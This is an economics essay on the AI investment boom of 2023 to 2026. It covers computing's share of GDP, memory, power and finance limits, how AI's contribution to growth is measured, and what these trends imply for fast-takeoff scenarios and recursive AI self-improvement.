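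Computers wear out faster than railways. Once a country has built its main lines, it can stop building and use them for decades. If 30% of computers wear out each year and the stock is worth 10% of GDP, replacing them costs 3% of GDP a year, even with no growth. A high investment share could therefore last longer than it did for railways, but only if revenue from the computers covers the cost of replacing them.

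### Memory and chips

Memory is the clearest physical shortage in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to receive data as fast as they can process it. This memory is becoming a binding constraint as AI models grow, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory chips, and dominate production of the high-bandwidth kind, so a buyer who can't get enough from one has almost no other suppliers to turn to.

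Advanced processors come from a similarly narrow supply chain, which depends on specialised printing machines, packaging and chemicals. Finished systems also seem to be scarce, given the high rents for racks of AI chips described in the first section. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether semiconductor production rises along with investment, which would mean that supply is catching up.

A factory takes about two years to build, so manufacturers have time to expand more than once within five years. They may be reluctant to, because a memory maker that builds for a boom could be left with idle factories when the boom ends. Buyers can take on some of that risk by prepaying or signing long contracts.

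### Electricity

Power is a small part of the cost of computing. For the rack in the first section, running costs were about a tenth of what it had to earn to cover its purchase. Even if electricity made up all of the running costs and its price doubled, the total cost would rise by less than 10%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users for power. But they can't buy a grid connection that hasn't been built yet, and chips without power lose value while earning nothing.

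Suppose the five companies spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, and all of it buys racks at $4.5 million each, including buildings and cooling. If each rack draws 150 kilowatts, one year's purchases would need roughly 36 gigawatts, or around 7% of average American electricity use. This is an overestimate, because some of the money will buy other things and some of the power won't come from the American grid. But if investment reached 10% of US GDP, the same calculation would give more than 100 gigawatts of new demand every year, and it is hard to see how power companies could keep up with that for long.

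Companies commit to data centres years ahead. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some don't begin until its 2031 financial year. These commitments reflect both Microsoft's confidence and how early it has to reserve space. Soto and colleagues warn that investment figures may increasingly understate the expansion, because companies that lease a data centre don't record the building as their own capital spending.

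### Finance

The largest technology companies could pay for the early part of the boom mostly from profits, but some now plan to spend more than they earn. Oracle expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, and Wachter and Wachter estimate its capital spending at $105 billion. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to help pay for this.

Borrowing has also become more expensive. In October 2026 the news site KSL reported that technology firms had borrowed huge sums over the past year, and that investors were paying more attention to the cost of projects with uncertain returns. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate to between 3.75% and 4% the month before. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics thought equipment investment was especially likely to slow if borrowing costs kept surging, and economists expected the boost from tax incentives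 to fade in 2027. But economists also estimated that business spending on equipment had grown at an annual rate of about 20% in the third quarter, so tighter financing had not yet stopped the boom.

### A five-year estimate

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' worldwide investment at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The next table extends these figures to 2031, assuming that GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars and that total private fixed investment stays at about 17.6% of GDP, its projected 2027 level.

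| Growth of spending after 2027 | Share of GDP in 2031 | Equivalent part of private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.4% | 19% |
| 20% a year | 5.7% | 33% |
| 44% a year, the rate estimated for 2027 | 12% | 68% |

The last case would require Americans to save far more, foreigners to lend far more, or other businesses and homebuilders to give up most of their investment. A range of 4 to 7% of GDP by 2031 seems more plausible, the top of which would about match the British railway peak. If other investment in hardware and software stays at about 3.5% of GDP, total computing investment would be roughly 8 to 10% of GDP, about twice its peak share in 2000. That estimate is probably a little high, because the companies' figures include land, buildings and sites abroad.

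The computing income share would rise later, as the new machines came into use, and only if customers paid enough for their output. A tenfold rise in either share within five years would need something closer to wartime mobilisation than to any of the private booms.

Memory, where the 2026 evidence of a shortage is clearest, is probably the first limit on the amount of computing, although power could easily become the main limit once new memory factories open. But a memory shortage doesn't necessarily limit spending on computing, since buyers with no good substitute may spend more in total as the price of memory rises.

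Finance will probably be the first limit on spending, and so on computing's share of investment, perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028. Companies can pay higher prices for scarce chips only while profits or lenders provide the money. If AI revenue grew as fast as investment, lenders would have little reason to hold back, and the pace of spending would depend on how quickly suppliers could build memory factories and power connections.

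## The AI investment boom of 2023 to 2026

American business investment in information-processing equipment and software rose from 4.0% of GDP in 2023 to about 4.9% in early 2026, half a percentage point above its level in 2000. The share grew about 8% a year, slightly faster than from 1976 to 1984, its previous period of fastest growth. So the long plateau in computing's share of investment has ended. Evidence that computers also earn a larger share of income is much weaker.

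### Computers have led the rise

The table shows investment as a share of GDP, both in current prices. The computer figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The wider category combines annual BEA data with a quarterly figure for 2026 from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, in the series *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025, and the 2026 rows use an assumed annual rate of $32 trillion.

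| Period | Computers and peripherals | All information-processing equipment and software |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 2026, first quarter | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 2026, second quarter | 1.3% | Not shown |

Firms bought computers at an annual rate of $106 billion in the third quarter of 2000 and $104 billion in the second quarter of 2017. The economy grew over those 17 years, so computers' share of GDP fell. By the second quarter of 2026, spending had reached an annual rate of $406 billion. Computers' share of GDP has more than doubled since 2023, but most of that rise only reversed the earlier decline.

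Computers account for about three-quarters of the rise in the wider category since 2023. Software investment reached an annual rate of $782 billion at the end of 2025, according to U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis data, but its share of GDP rose only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Much of this spending is on ordinary business software that firms would have bought without AI.

Data-centre buildings are a small, separate category in the accounts. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts investment in data centres, computers and software together at about 3.5% of GDP, a record. Computers and software alone made up nearly all of that in late 2025, which leaves perhaps 0.1% of GDP for the buildings. According to Apricitas, the total is probably too low, because official statistics don't capture computer parts and some software development well.

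To separate AI from other computing, Epoch AI counts only the computer spending above its earlier trend, then adds data-centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. If computer investment would have stayed at 0.5% of GDP without AI, the boom had added about 0.7% of GDP to it by the second quarter of 2026.

The share probably rose again in the third quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation and 6.2% in current dollars. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment grew at a 37.4% rate in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software, after inflation. At those rates, the wider category would be slightly over 5% of GDP.

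These figures will change. The computer series dates from July 2026, before BEA's annual revision in September, and the revisions to data from the dot-com boom were large. Chinn (2026), in *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust*, shows that BEA has lowered its estimate of business investment growth in early 2000 from the 19.1% it reported in 2001 to 14.4%.

### Computers are getting more expensive

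Computer prices fell for decades, whether computing's share of the economy was rising or falling, but now they are rising. The economist Dean Baker reports in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3% within the quarter.

The official accounts confirm the direction up to early 2026 when growth in spending is compared with growth in quantity. In the first quarter of 2026, spending was 73.3% higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, and quantity was 65.4% higher, according to FRED's *Real gross private domestic investment*. Prices had therefore risen by between 4 and 5%, depending on which revision one uses. The same calculation gives 0.6% for the year to early 2025 and 1.8% for the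 year to the end of 2025, so price rises were already speeding up. The 13.1% fits that pattern, but it is provisional because it comes from the first estimate for the quarter.

Memory is one obvious cause. Wells reports that consumer prices for memory chips recently rose more than 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other buyers. Prices across the wider category were roughly flat until late 2025. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell 0.4% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, which suggests that software got slightly cheaper while equipment got more expensive.

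Higher prices explain little of the rise in computers' share so far, because prices rose only 4 or 5% while quantity rose 65%. They could explain much more later in 2026. If the quantity of computers grew at the 37.4% rate reported for all information-processing equipment, and prices grew at 13.1%, price would account for over a quarter of the growth in spending. Firms would then be devoting more of GDP to computing partly because it had become scarce.

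The models predict this when σ is below one. A share that rises this way could fall again when new chip factories open, even if firms keep buying more computers every year.

Revisions to software prices can also change real investment without changing software's share of spending. GDP growth for the third quarter was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% between the first and second estimates. According to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices.

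### Imports and the 92% claim

Many of the computers bought in the boom are imported, so the investment share is a poor measure of how much AI adds to American output. When a company imports a rack of AI chips for $4.5 million, investment rises by that amount but GDP doesn't, because BEA subtracts imports to remove the foreign production it has counted under investment. The work of the American electricians who install the rack does add to GDP, and so does whatever the rack later produces.

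Wells repeats a claim that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. BEA estimated at the time that GDP shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and grew at a 3.8% rate in the second. The average was 1.6%, and 92% of that is about 1.5 percentage points. The claim appears to count investment before subtracting imports.

BEA also calculates how fast GDP would have grown without final sales of computers. These sales include purchases by firms, households and governments, minus imports. According to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, growth without them was −0.28% in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.56% in the second. The average is again 1.6%, so leaving computers out makes no visible difference. Before subtracting imports, computer investment appeared to add 0.48 points in the first quarter and 0.38 in the second, according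 to FRED.

Two quarters are a short period, and early 2025 was unusual because firms were stockpiling imports ahead of tariffs. A computer that arrived in March and sat in a warehouse would lower final sales that quarter. But the pattern was the same for the whole year. According to FRED, information-processing equipment appears to have added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025 before subtracting imports, while final sales of computers contributed 0.01 points. BEA (2026) estimates that the economy grew 2.1% that year.

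This excludes software, most of which Americans write themselves. Software investment is 2.4% of GDP and rose about 5% in the first half of 2025, which added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to the annual rate of GDP growth. Even if AI had caused all of that increase, which it surely didn't, it would explain about a sixth of GDP growth in that half-year. Data-centre construction would add a little more.

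The growth figures used in the claim have also changed. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives revised rates of 0.1% and 4% for the same two quarters. Growth therefore averaged about 2%, and the same 1.5 percentage points from investment would be just over 70% of it, even without correcting for imports.

The import correction still seems necessary in late 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. This may overcorrect, since some imported semiconductors go into cars and phones. But the result is striking because GDP grew at a 4.3% rate that quarter and newspapers gave AI much of the credit.

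BEA estimates investment in this equipment mostly from import data, according to Inside the Suits' *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*. If BEA assigns too many imported machines to business investment, it overstates computing's share of investment, but most of the error doesn't reach GDP because GDP subtracts imports.

Accounting can't show how much growth AI *caused*. Baker thinks that rising share prices, due in large part to AI, have led richer households to spend more, which would add to AI's effect. He also thinks AI is crowding out other investment. Builders in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Without the boom, some of the workers building data centres would have built something else. AI's net effect on growth could be well above zero,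 but the accounts don't support a figure near 92%.

### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

The official accounts spread AI across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure AI as a single economy. They imagine all AI data centres and laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to everyone else. AI GDP is the value of the island's output minus the value of its imports.

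They build the estimate in four steps:

1. They start from projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use. From each chip's power draw and the mix of chips in use, they work out how many hours the chips ran.
2. They multiply those hours by rental prices. This gives spending on AI compute of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assume that half the compute goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. They count training as investment in models, and value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference.
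4. They subtract the cost of electricity and labour.

For 2025, $109.6 billion of training plus $164.4 billion of services, minus about $23 billion of imports from the human economy, comes to $250.7 billion. That is 0.8% of US GDP, up from about 0.15% in 2023.

Several of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide compute between training and inference. The $164 billion is an estimate rather than a total of observed payments, and it includes the value of chatbots that people use for free. Korinek and McKelvey also keep the rent for each type of chip constant over time, so their "nominal" growth would miss a general rise or fall in rents. As a check, they made a separate estimate from global chip sales, which shows even faster growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

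Their most quoted result is that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than 2,000% a year, while spending on compute grew just over 140%. The table shows how many times larger each measure was in 2025 than in 2024.

| Measure | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.4 |
| Physical computing power | 3.1 |
| Training, adjusted for better algorithms | 8.9 |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 39 |
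| All AI production, adjusted for quality | 24 |

Newer chips do more work per dollar, so physical computing power grew faster than spending. Better algorithms also reduced the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by about 65% a year.

The adjustment for inference is much larger. Companies charge for AI by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. At a fixed level of benchmark performance, the lowest price per token fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models also gave longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, so output per dollar rose about 16-fold (35 / 2.2). Since spending rose 2.4-fold, quality-adjusted inference rose about 39-fold. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a summary of the work by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), attributes the largest share of growth to better algorithms, ahead of new data centres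 and better chips.

The result depends heavily on which price is used. Korinek and McKelvey track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. With the 38.5% annual price fall that Bontadini and colleagues found for leading models, the estimated growth of inference in 2025 would be about fourfold instead of 39-fold. The larger figure is reasonable for someone who needs only last year's quality, such as a shop that sorts customer emails. It probably overstates the gain for most users, because a model that scores twice as well on a test is rarely worth twice as much to them. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

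AI GDP in 2025 was 0.8% of US GDP at 2025 prices, but at 2023 prices it would be $31.2 trillion, slightly more than the entire US economy. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to the long history of semiconductors, where output soared but the industry's share of GDP stayed modest because prices fell almost as fast.

Unlike spending on semiconductors, spending on AI has grown very quickly despite the falling price. If firms bought 24 times as much AI only because it became 90% cheaper, σ would be about 1.4, higher than almost every estimate for computing in the past. But many buyers are new, and half of the compute goes to training, which AI companies do for themselves before they have anything to sell. The figures are therefore consistent with a σ below one combined with a burst of automation and investment.

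Korinek and McKelvey expect the pattern to change if AI becomes a good substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so fast. More of the growth in AI's output would show up as growth in spending, and AI's share of the economy could rise abruptly.

### Two extrapolations

Computer investment was 60% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and investment in the wider category was 19% higher in the first quarter. GDP was growing about 6% a year in current dollars, so computers' share of GDP was growing about 52% a year and the wider category's share about 12%. The table assumes both shares keep growing at these rates.

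| | Latest share of GDP | Growth of share | Share in 2031 | Year it reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 1.3% | 52% a year | 10% | 2034 |
| All information-processing equipment and software | 4.9% | 12% a year | 9% | 2042 |

These two projections can't both be right, since computers would be a larger share of GDP in 2031 than the whole category they belong to. Either computers' share must grow more slowly than projected, or the wider category's share must grow faster.

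Neither rate is stable. Spending on computers rose 18% in the first quarter of 2026 and 6% in the second. An extrapolation from 2000 would have missed the reversal that ended the last boom. Computer investment fell 25% in the year after the third quarter of 2000, and firms didn't spend as many dollars on computers again until 2012.

The limits on supply and finance described in the previous section also make the 52% rate hard to sustain. The 9% for the wider category happens to fall within the range those limits suggested, but extending a trend adds no support to that estimate. A Brookings paper that takes a more detailed approach estimates that AI infrastructure, including power systems, could average 3.63% of GDP through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). That would be a larger annual share than in two earlier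 American infrastructure booms, but far below 10%.

### Spending ahead of income

Buying computers counts as investment immediately, but it raises the computing income share only once the computers generate income. Until then, much of the money spent becomes profit for chipmakers, which is income from producing computers rather than owning them.

Suppose all of the $755 billion that the five largest technology investors plan to spend in 2026 bought computers like the one in the first section, which lose 20% of their value to wear each year and are financed at 5% interest. Those computers would need to earn about $190 billion a year if computer prices stayed flat, or about $340 billion if prices resumed falling 20% a year. The true figures are somewhat lower because part of the money buys buildings, which last longer.

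Revenue at the leading AI companies is growing fast but is still small by comparison. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unconfirmed, and both are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Together they come to about $135 billion, or 0.4% of US GDP, although some of the customers are abroad.

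That comparison is a little unfair to the investors, because $135 billion understates what AI hardware brings in. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell AI services, and Meta uses AI to sell advertising. But AI companies have to pay staff and other costs out of their revenue. They also rent some of their chips with money raised from investors, which the cloud provider records as income before any user has paid for the service meant to justify the spending.

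Borrowing makes the gap riskier. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Wells, and Meta borrowed $26 billion of the $29 billion for a data-centre expansion. By November 2026 investors were less patient. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) mentions a recent AI-led fall in share prices.

Rising computer prices will also make the official estimate of computing income harder to interpret, because the rental-cost formula depends on expected prices. If owners expect prices to rise 4% a year instead of falling 20%, the $1,000 computer in the first section has to earn only $210 a year instead of $450. Estimated computing income could therefore fall during a shortage, even though the actual rent on AI chips is unusually high.

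Korinek and McKelvey's figures allow a rough estimate of how far computing's share of income might have risen. They subtract wages and electricity, which leaves approximately the gross return on chips and models. That return grew by about 0.7% of GDP between 2023 and 2025. Computing income was roughly 2.3% of GDP in 2022, so adding all of that growth would bring it to about 3%, slightly below its peak of 3.2% around 2000. The estimate is generous because it counts income that AI companies are assumed to earn from training their own models. Another year of growth at 145% would raise the share to about 4% of GDP, a new record, if customers paid enough to cover it.

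## What the evidence implies for fast-takeoff scenarios

The slow movement of computing's share is the basis of an argument against a fast takeoff:

1. In a fast takeoff, computers come to do much of the economy's work within a few years.
2. Computing's share of the economy would therefore rise quickly.
3. Computing's share has moved slowly for decades.
4. A share that has moved slowly will probably keep doing so, which makes a fast takeoff unlikely.

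This is a reasonable argument against explosive growth, meaning a takeoff in economic output. It is a much weaker argument against a takeoff in AI capability, which could begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

### Hanson's debate and his bets

Robin Hanson, whose growth model appears in an earlier section, has come closest to making this argument. In late 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, they focused on how likely a very sudden takeoff ("foom") was. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, which didn't happen at any single moment, while Yudkowsky expected a lightning-fast takeoff.

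They also disagreed about how far to trust past trends. In *The Weak Inside View*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so do ten million years of thinking in a decade. He finds it absurd that their chips would be only a hundred times faster by the end of that decade, as the usual trend implies, and complains that the other side is "just extending the same graph on outward".

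But the debate was mostly about a *local* explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of one, in which a single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and make a big advance in software. A project that small could not show up in national statistics, so computing's share of the economy is not evidence against it.

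Hanson (2014) later connected automation to computing's share of the economy in *AI Boom Bet Offers*. He reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, firms would want much more of it, and much more hardware to run it on. Computer and electronics hardware had fallen from 2.3% of the US economy in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that it would not pass 5% by 2025. One person took the bet for $50, which put $1,000 of Hanson's money at risk. Hanson could expect a profit only if his chance of losing was below about 5%.

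In another bet, he staked $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025. In January 2025 he added a note that he had won, naming only his opponent in the labour bet. He very probably won the hardware bet too, since US investment in computers was only 0.9% of GDP in 2025 and many of the computers were imported.

Hanson deserves credit for making a specific forecast when many people expected mass automation. But between 2014 and 2025 AI went from labelling photographs to writing software, and the share he chose would barely have reflected that progress. It leaves out software and imported chips, so it could stay flat during a boom that ran on Taiwanese hardware.

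Hanson has never ruled out very fast growth. In a 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he suggested that the world economy might switch to a fast growth mode in about a century and a half, perhaps sooner with the right technology. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that foom "wasn't a zero probability scenario" but that many people overestimated it.

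### Does explosive growth need a large computing share?

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly convincing for a takeoff in output. If computing earns 3% of income and σ is one, doubling effective compute raises output by about 2%. Raising output by 30% in a single year this way would require a 6,000-fold increase in effective compute, or between 12 and 13 doublings. If computing earned 30% of income, a 2.4-fold increase would be enough. So a takeoff in output requires either a much larger share for computing or growth in effective compute that seems out of reach.

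AI could avoid this constraint by inventing things. A few million AI researchers might earn very little of the world's income but come up with better batteries, drugs and factory designs that raise productivity everywhere, with most of the gain going to customers. But people or machines would still have to build the factories and test the drugs. If people do that work, it limits growth, and if machines do it, computing and robots would presumably earn a growing share of income.

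A takeoff in capability does not require step 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes such a takeoff unfolding over months in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Computing's share of income could stay at a few percent throughout, because the new systems would not have had time to replace many workers.

### When better software lowers the share

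The most serious problem for step 2 is that better software can multiply effective compute without any new hardware. Suppose computing earns 1% of income and a software breakthrough makes effective compute ten times cheaper. The table shows what happens if computers take over no new tasks, using the price formula from the section on cheaper computing and the equivalent formula for quantities.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
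|---|---|---|
| Computing's share before anyone adds or retires hardware | 0.1% | 3% |
| Rent per chip at that point | A tenth of its old level | About three times its old level |
| Computing's share once hardware has adjusted | 0.3% | 9% |
| Hardware in use by then | About a third as much | Ten times as much |

If σ is 0.5, computing's share falls to 0.3% even though every chip can do ten times as much. The share can therefore fall even when capability jumps.

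Even with σ at 2, the share reaches 9% only after chip makers build ten times as much hardware. Until then, the share only triples. A takeoff lasting months would be over before new chip factories opened.

The example assumes that the breakthrough lowers prices for users. If one company kept its method secret and charged the old price, its profits would count as income from software, and computing's share could rise. The share would also rise if the better software could do work that people do now. So if computing's share falls after a breakthrough, AI has probably improved mainly at tasks that computers already did.

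### How much slow movement in the past proves

Step 3 was true until the investment boom that began in 2023, and it may still be true of computing's share of *income*.

Step 4 requires a reason to expect the slow pace to continue, and Hanson (2015) offers one in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*. Computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years, yet automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. If a large group of jobs needed about the same amount of computing, falling prices should at some point have made them all automatable at once. That hadn't happened, so he inferred that jobs are spread fairly evenly by how much computing they need.

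Hanson makes a similar argument about progress in AI research, which he thinks comes mostly from many small advances. In the interview with AI Impacts, he says that if human-level AI depended on a single breakthrough that would take two centuries on average, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. The chance is much lower if it depends on thousands of small steps and researchers are only halfway there.

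But his estimate of the time left until human-level AI now looks too long. In 2015 he reported that experienced researchers typically thought their fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years, which implied two to four more centuries. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, according to an Anthropic report that Cunningham and co-authors cite in a paper discussed below. That is one narrow test, run by the company that sells the model, but the result is hard to reconcile with a wait of centuries.

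Others reject extrapolation from economic shares. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker says that Hanson likes to extrapolate the fraction of the economy that AI has automated, which would put full automation centuries away. The speaker would rather list the core capabilities AI needs for a broad economic effect and count how many it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. Counting capabilities measures the cause of automation instead of a delayed effect, but it requires a correct list of capabilities, which nobody has.

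A low share can also end abruptly, as it does in some versions of Korinek and Suh's and Restrepo's growth models.

Computing's low share of the economy is evidence against an imminent takeoff in output, but not very strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that growth will explode within a few years. If a low share is certain when no takeoff is coming and 70% likely shortly before one, seeing a low share should lower their estimate only to about 7%. The 70% is a guess. If a takeoff almost always began with a decade of rising shares, a low share today would be much stronger evidence that none was close.

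### The software feedback loop

Yudkowsky's side of the debate depends on AI improving AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of self-sustaining acceleration that one can try to measure. AI progress must keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

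In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the amount of hardware stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes a year.

| Effect of doubling total research | First doubling | Second | Third |
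|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises 1.4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Efficiency doubles | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Efficiency rises fourfold | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

In the last row, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 41 months. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then, but a few years of such progress would still be a takeoff in capability and would require no new chips.

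However, more researchers may not produce proportionally more progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that an economy with twice the inputs can always make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one team would. If AI researchers can't divide the work well, full automation might make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

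Cunningham and colleagues also explain how the loop could produce a spurt that soon fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. The other process then uses almost all the compute, and further work on the first can save very little.

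### The reply that experiments need computers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

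How serious this is depends on the σ between research labour and experimental compute. If σ is high, researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, but if it is low, chips would limit progress almost completely. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices, but Cunningham and co-authors call the findings inconclusive.

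Algorithmic progress may also depend on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and co-authors describe an extreme version of this dependence, in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute available for training. But they also suggest a more optimistic reading, that researchers found algorithms suited to larger runs because companies kept making their runs larger. In that case, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement if the supply of chips stopped growing.

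The compute bottleneck slows a takeoff, but it also makes computing's share more useful as a warning sign. If progress depends on more chips, companies have to buy them, and the purchases show up in the investment share within months. A takeoff driven by software alone may not raise the share, so sceptics can't rely on a flat share to rule out a takeoff unless chips are the bottleneck.

### Models that add the rest of the economy

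AI companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think individual firms are already doing this. Such reinvestment can speed up AI progress without visibly affecting GDP, but it still raises computing's share of the economy because these firms invest more.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff speed that centred on compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and lets higher output pay for more research. In this model, growth explodes if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

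In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This suggests that computing's share of the wider economy could still be small when growth starts to accelerate. But the simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research, so it doesn't help predict whether or when that will happen. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but the slow spread of electric motors and computers gives little reason to assume that it will.

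### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough estimate in September 2026 that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The calculation starts from estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also about triples, which corresponds to the middle row of the table above. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research effort about threefold, or roughly 15% per point.

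They estimate how much each point now adds to productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They treat the earlier model's effect on engineers' productivity as roughly zero. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and Cunningham and co-authors think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4% per point. Labor is also only one input into research. Cunningham and co-authors cite an estimate that salaries are a third of the cost of model training. If the same share applies to research, quadrupling researchers' productivity raises total research effort by only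 about 3% per point.

Other errors could push the answer the other way. One cited estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7.5%, and 9% would exceed it. The average could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight produced a gain of about 19%.

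METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors on an earlier version of it, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That seems right. The estimate is decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2027 or 2028, because the quantity that matters most is poorly measured and appears to be rising.

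Even a real acceleration in AI progress might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer, but slowly at managing a building site. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI capability could then take off by some measures while economic growth stays ordinary.

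### What each scenario predicts

The table compares an ordinary investment boom with three kinds of takeoff. The predictions are based on the models in earlier sections and the arguments above. The predictions about interest rates are the least certain.

| Scenario | Computing's share | Prices | Real interest rates | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
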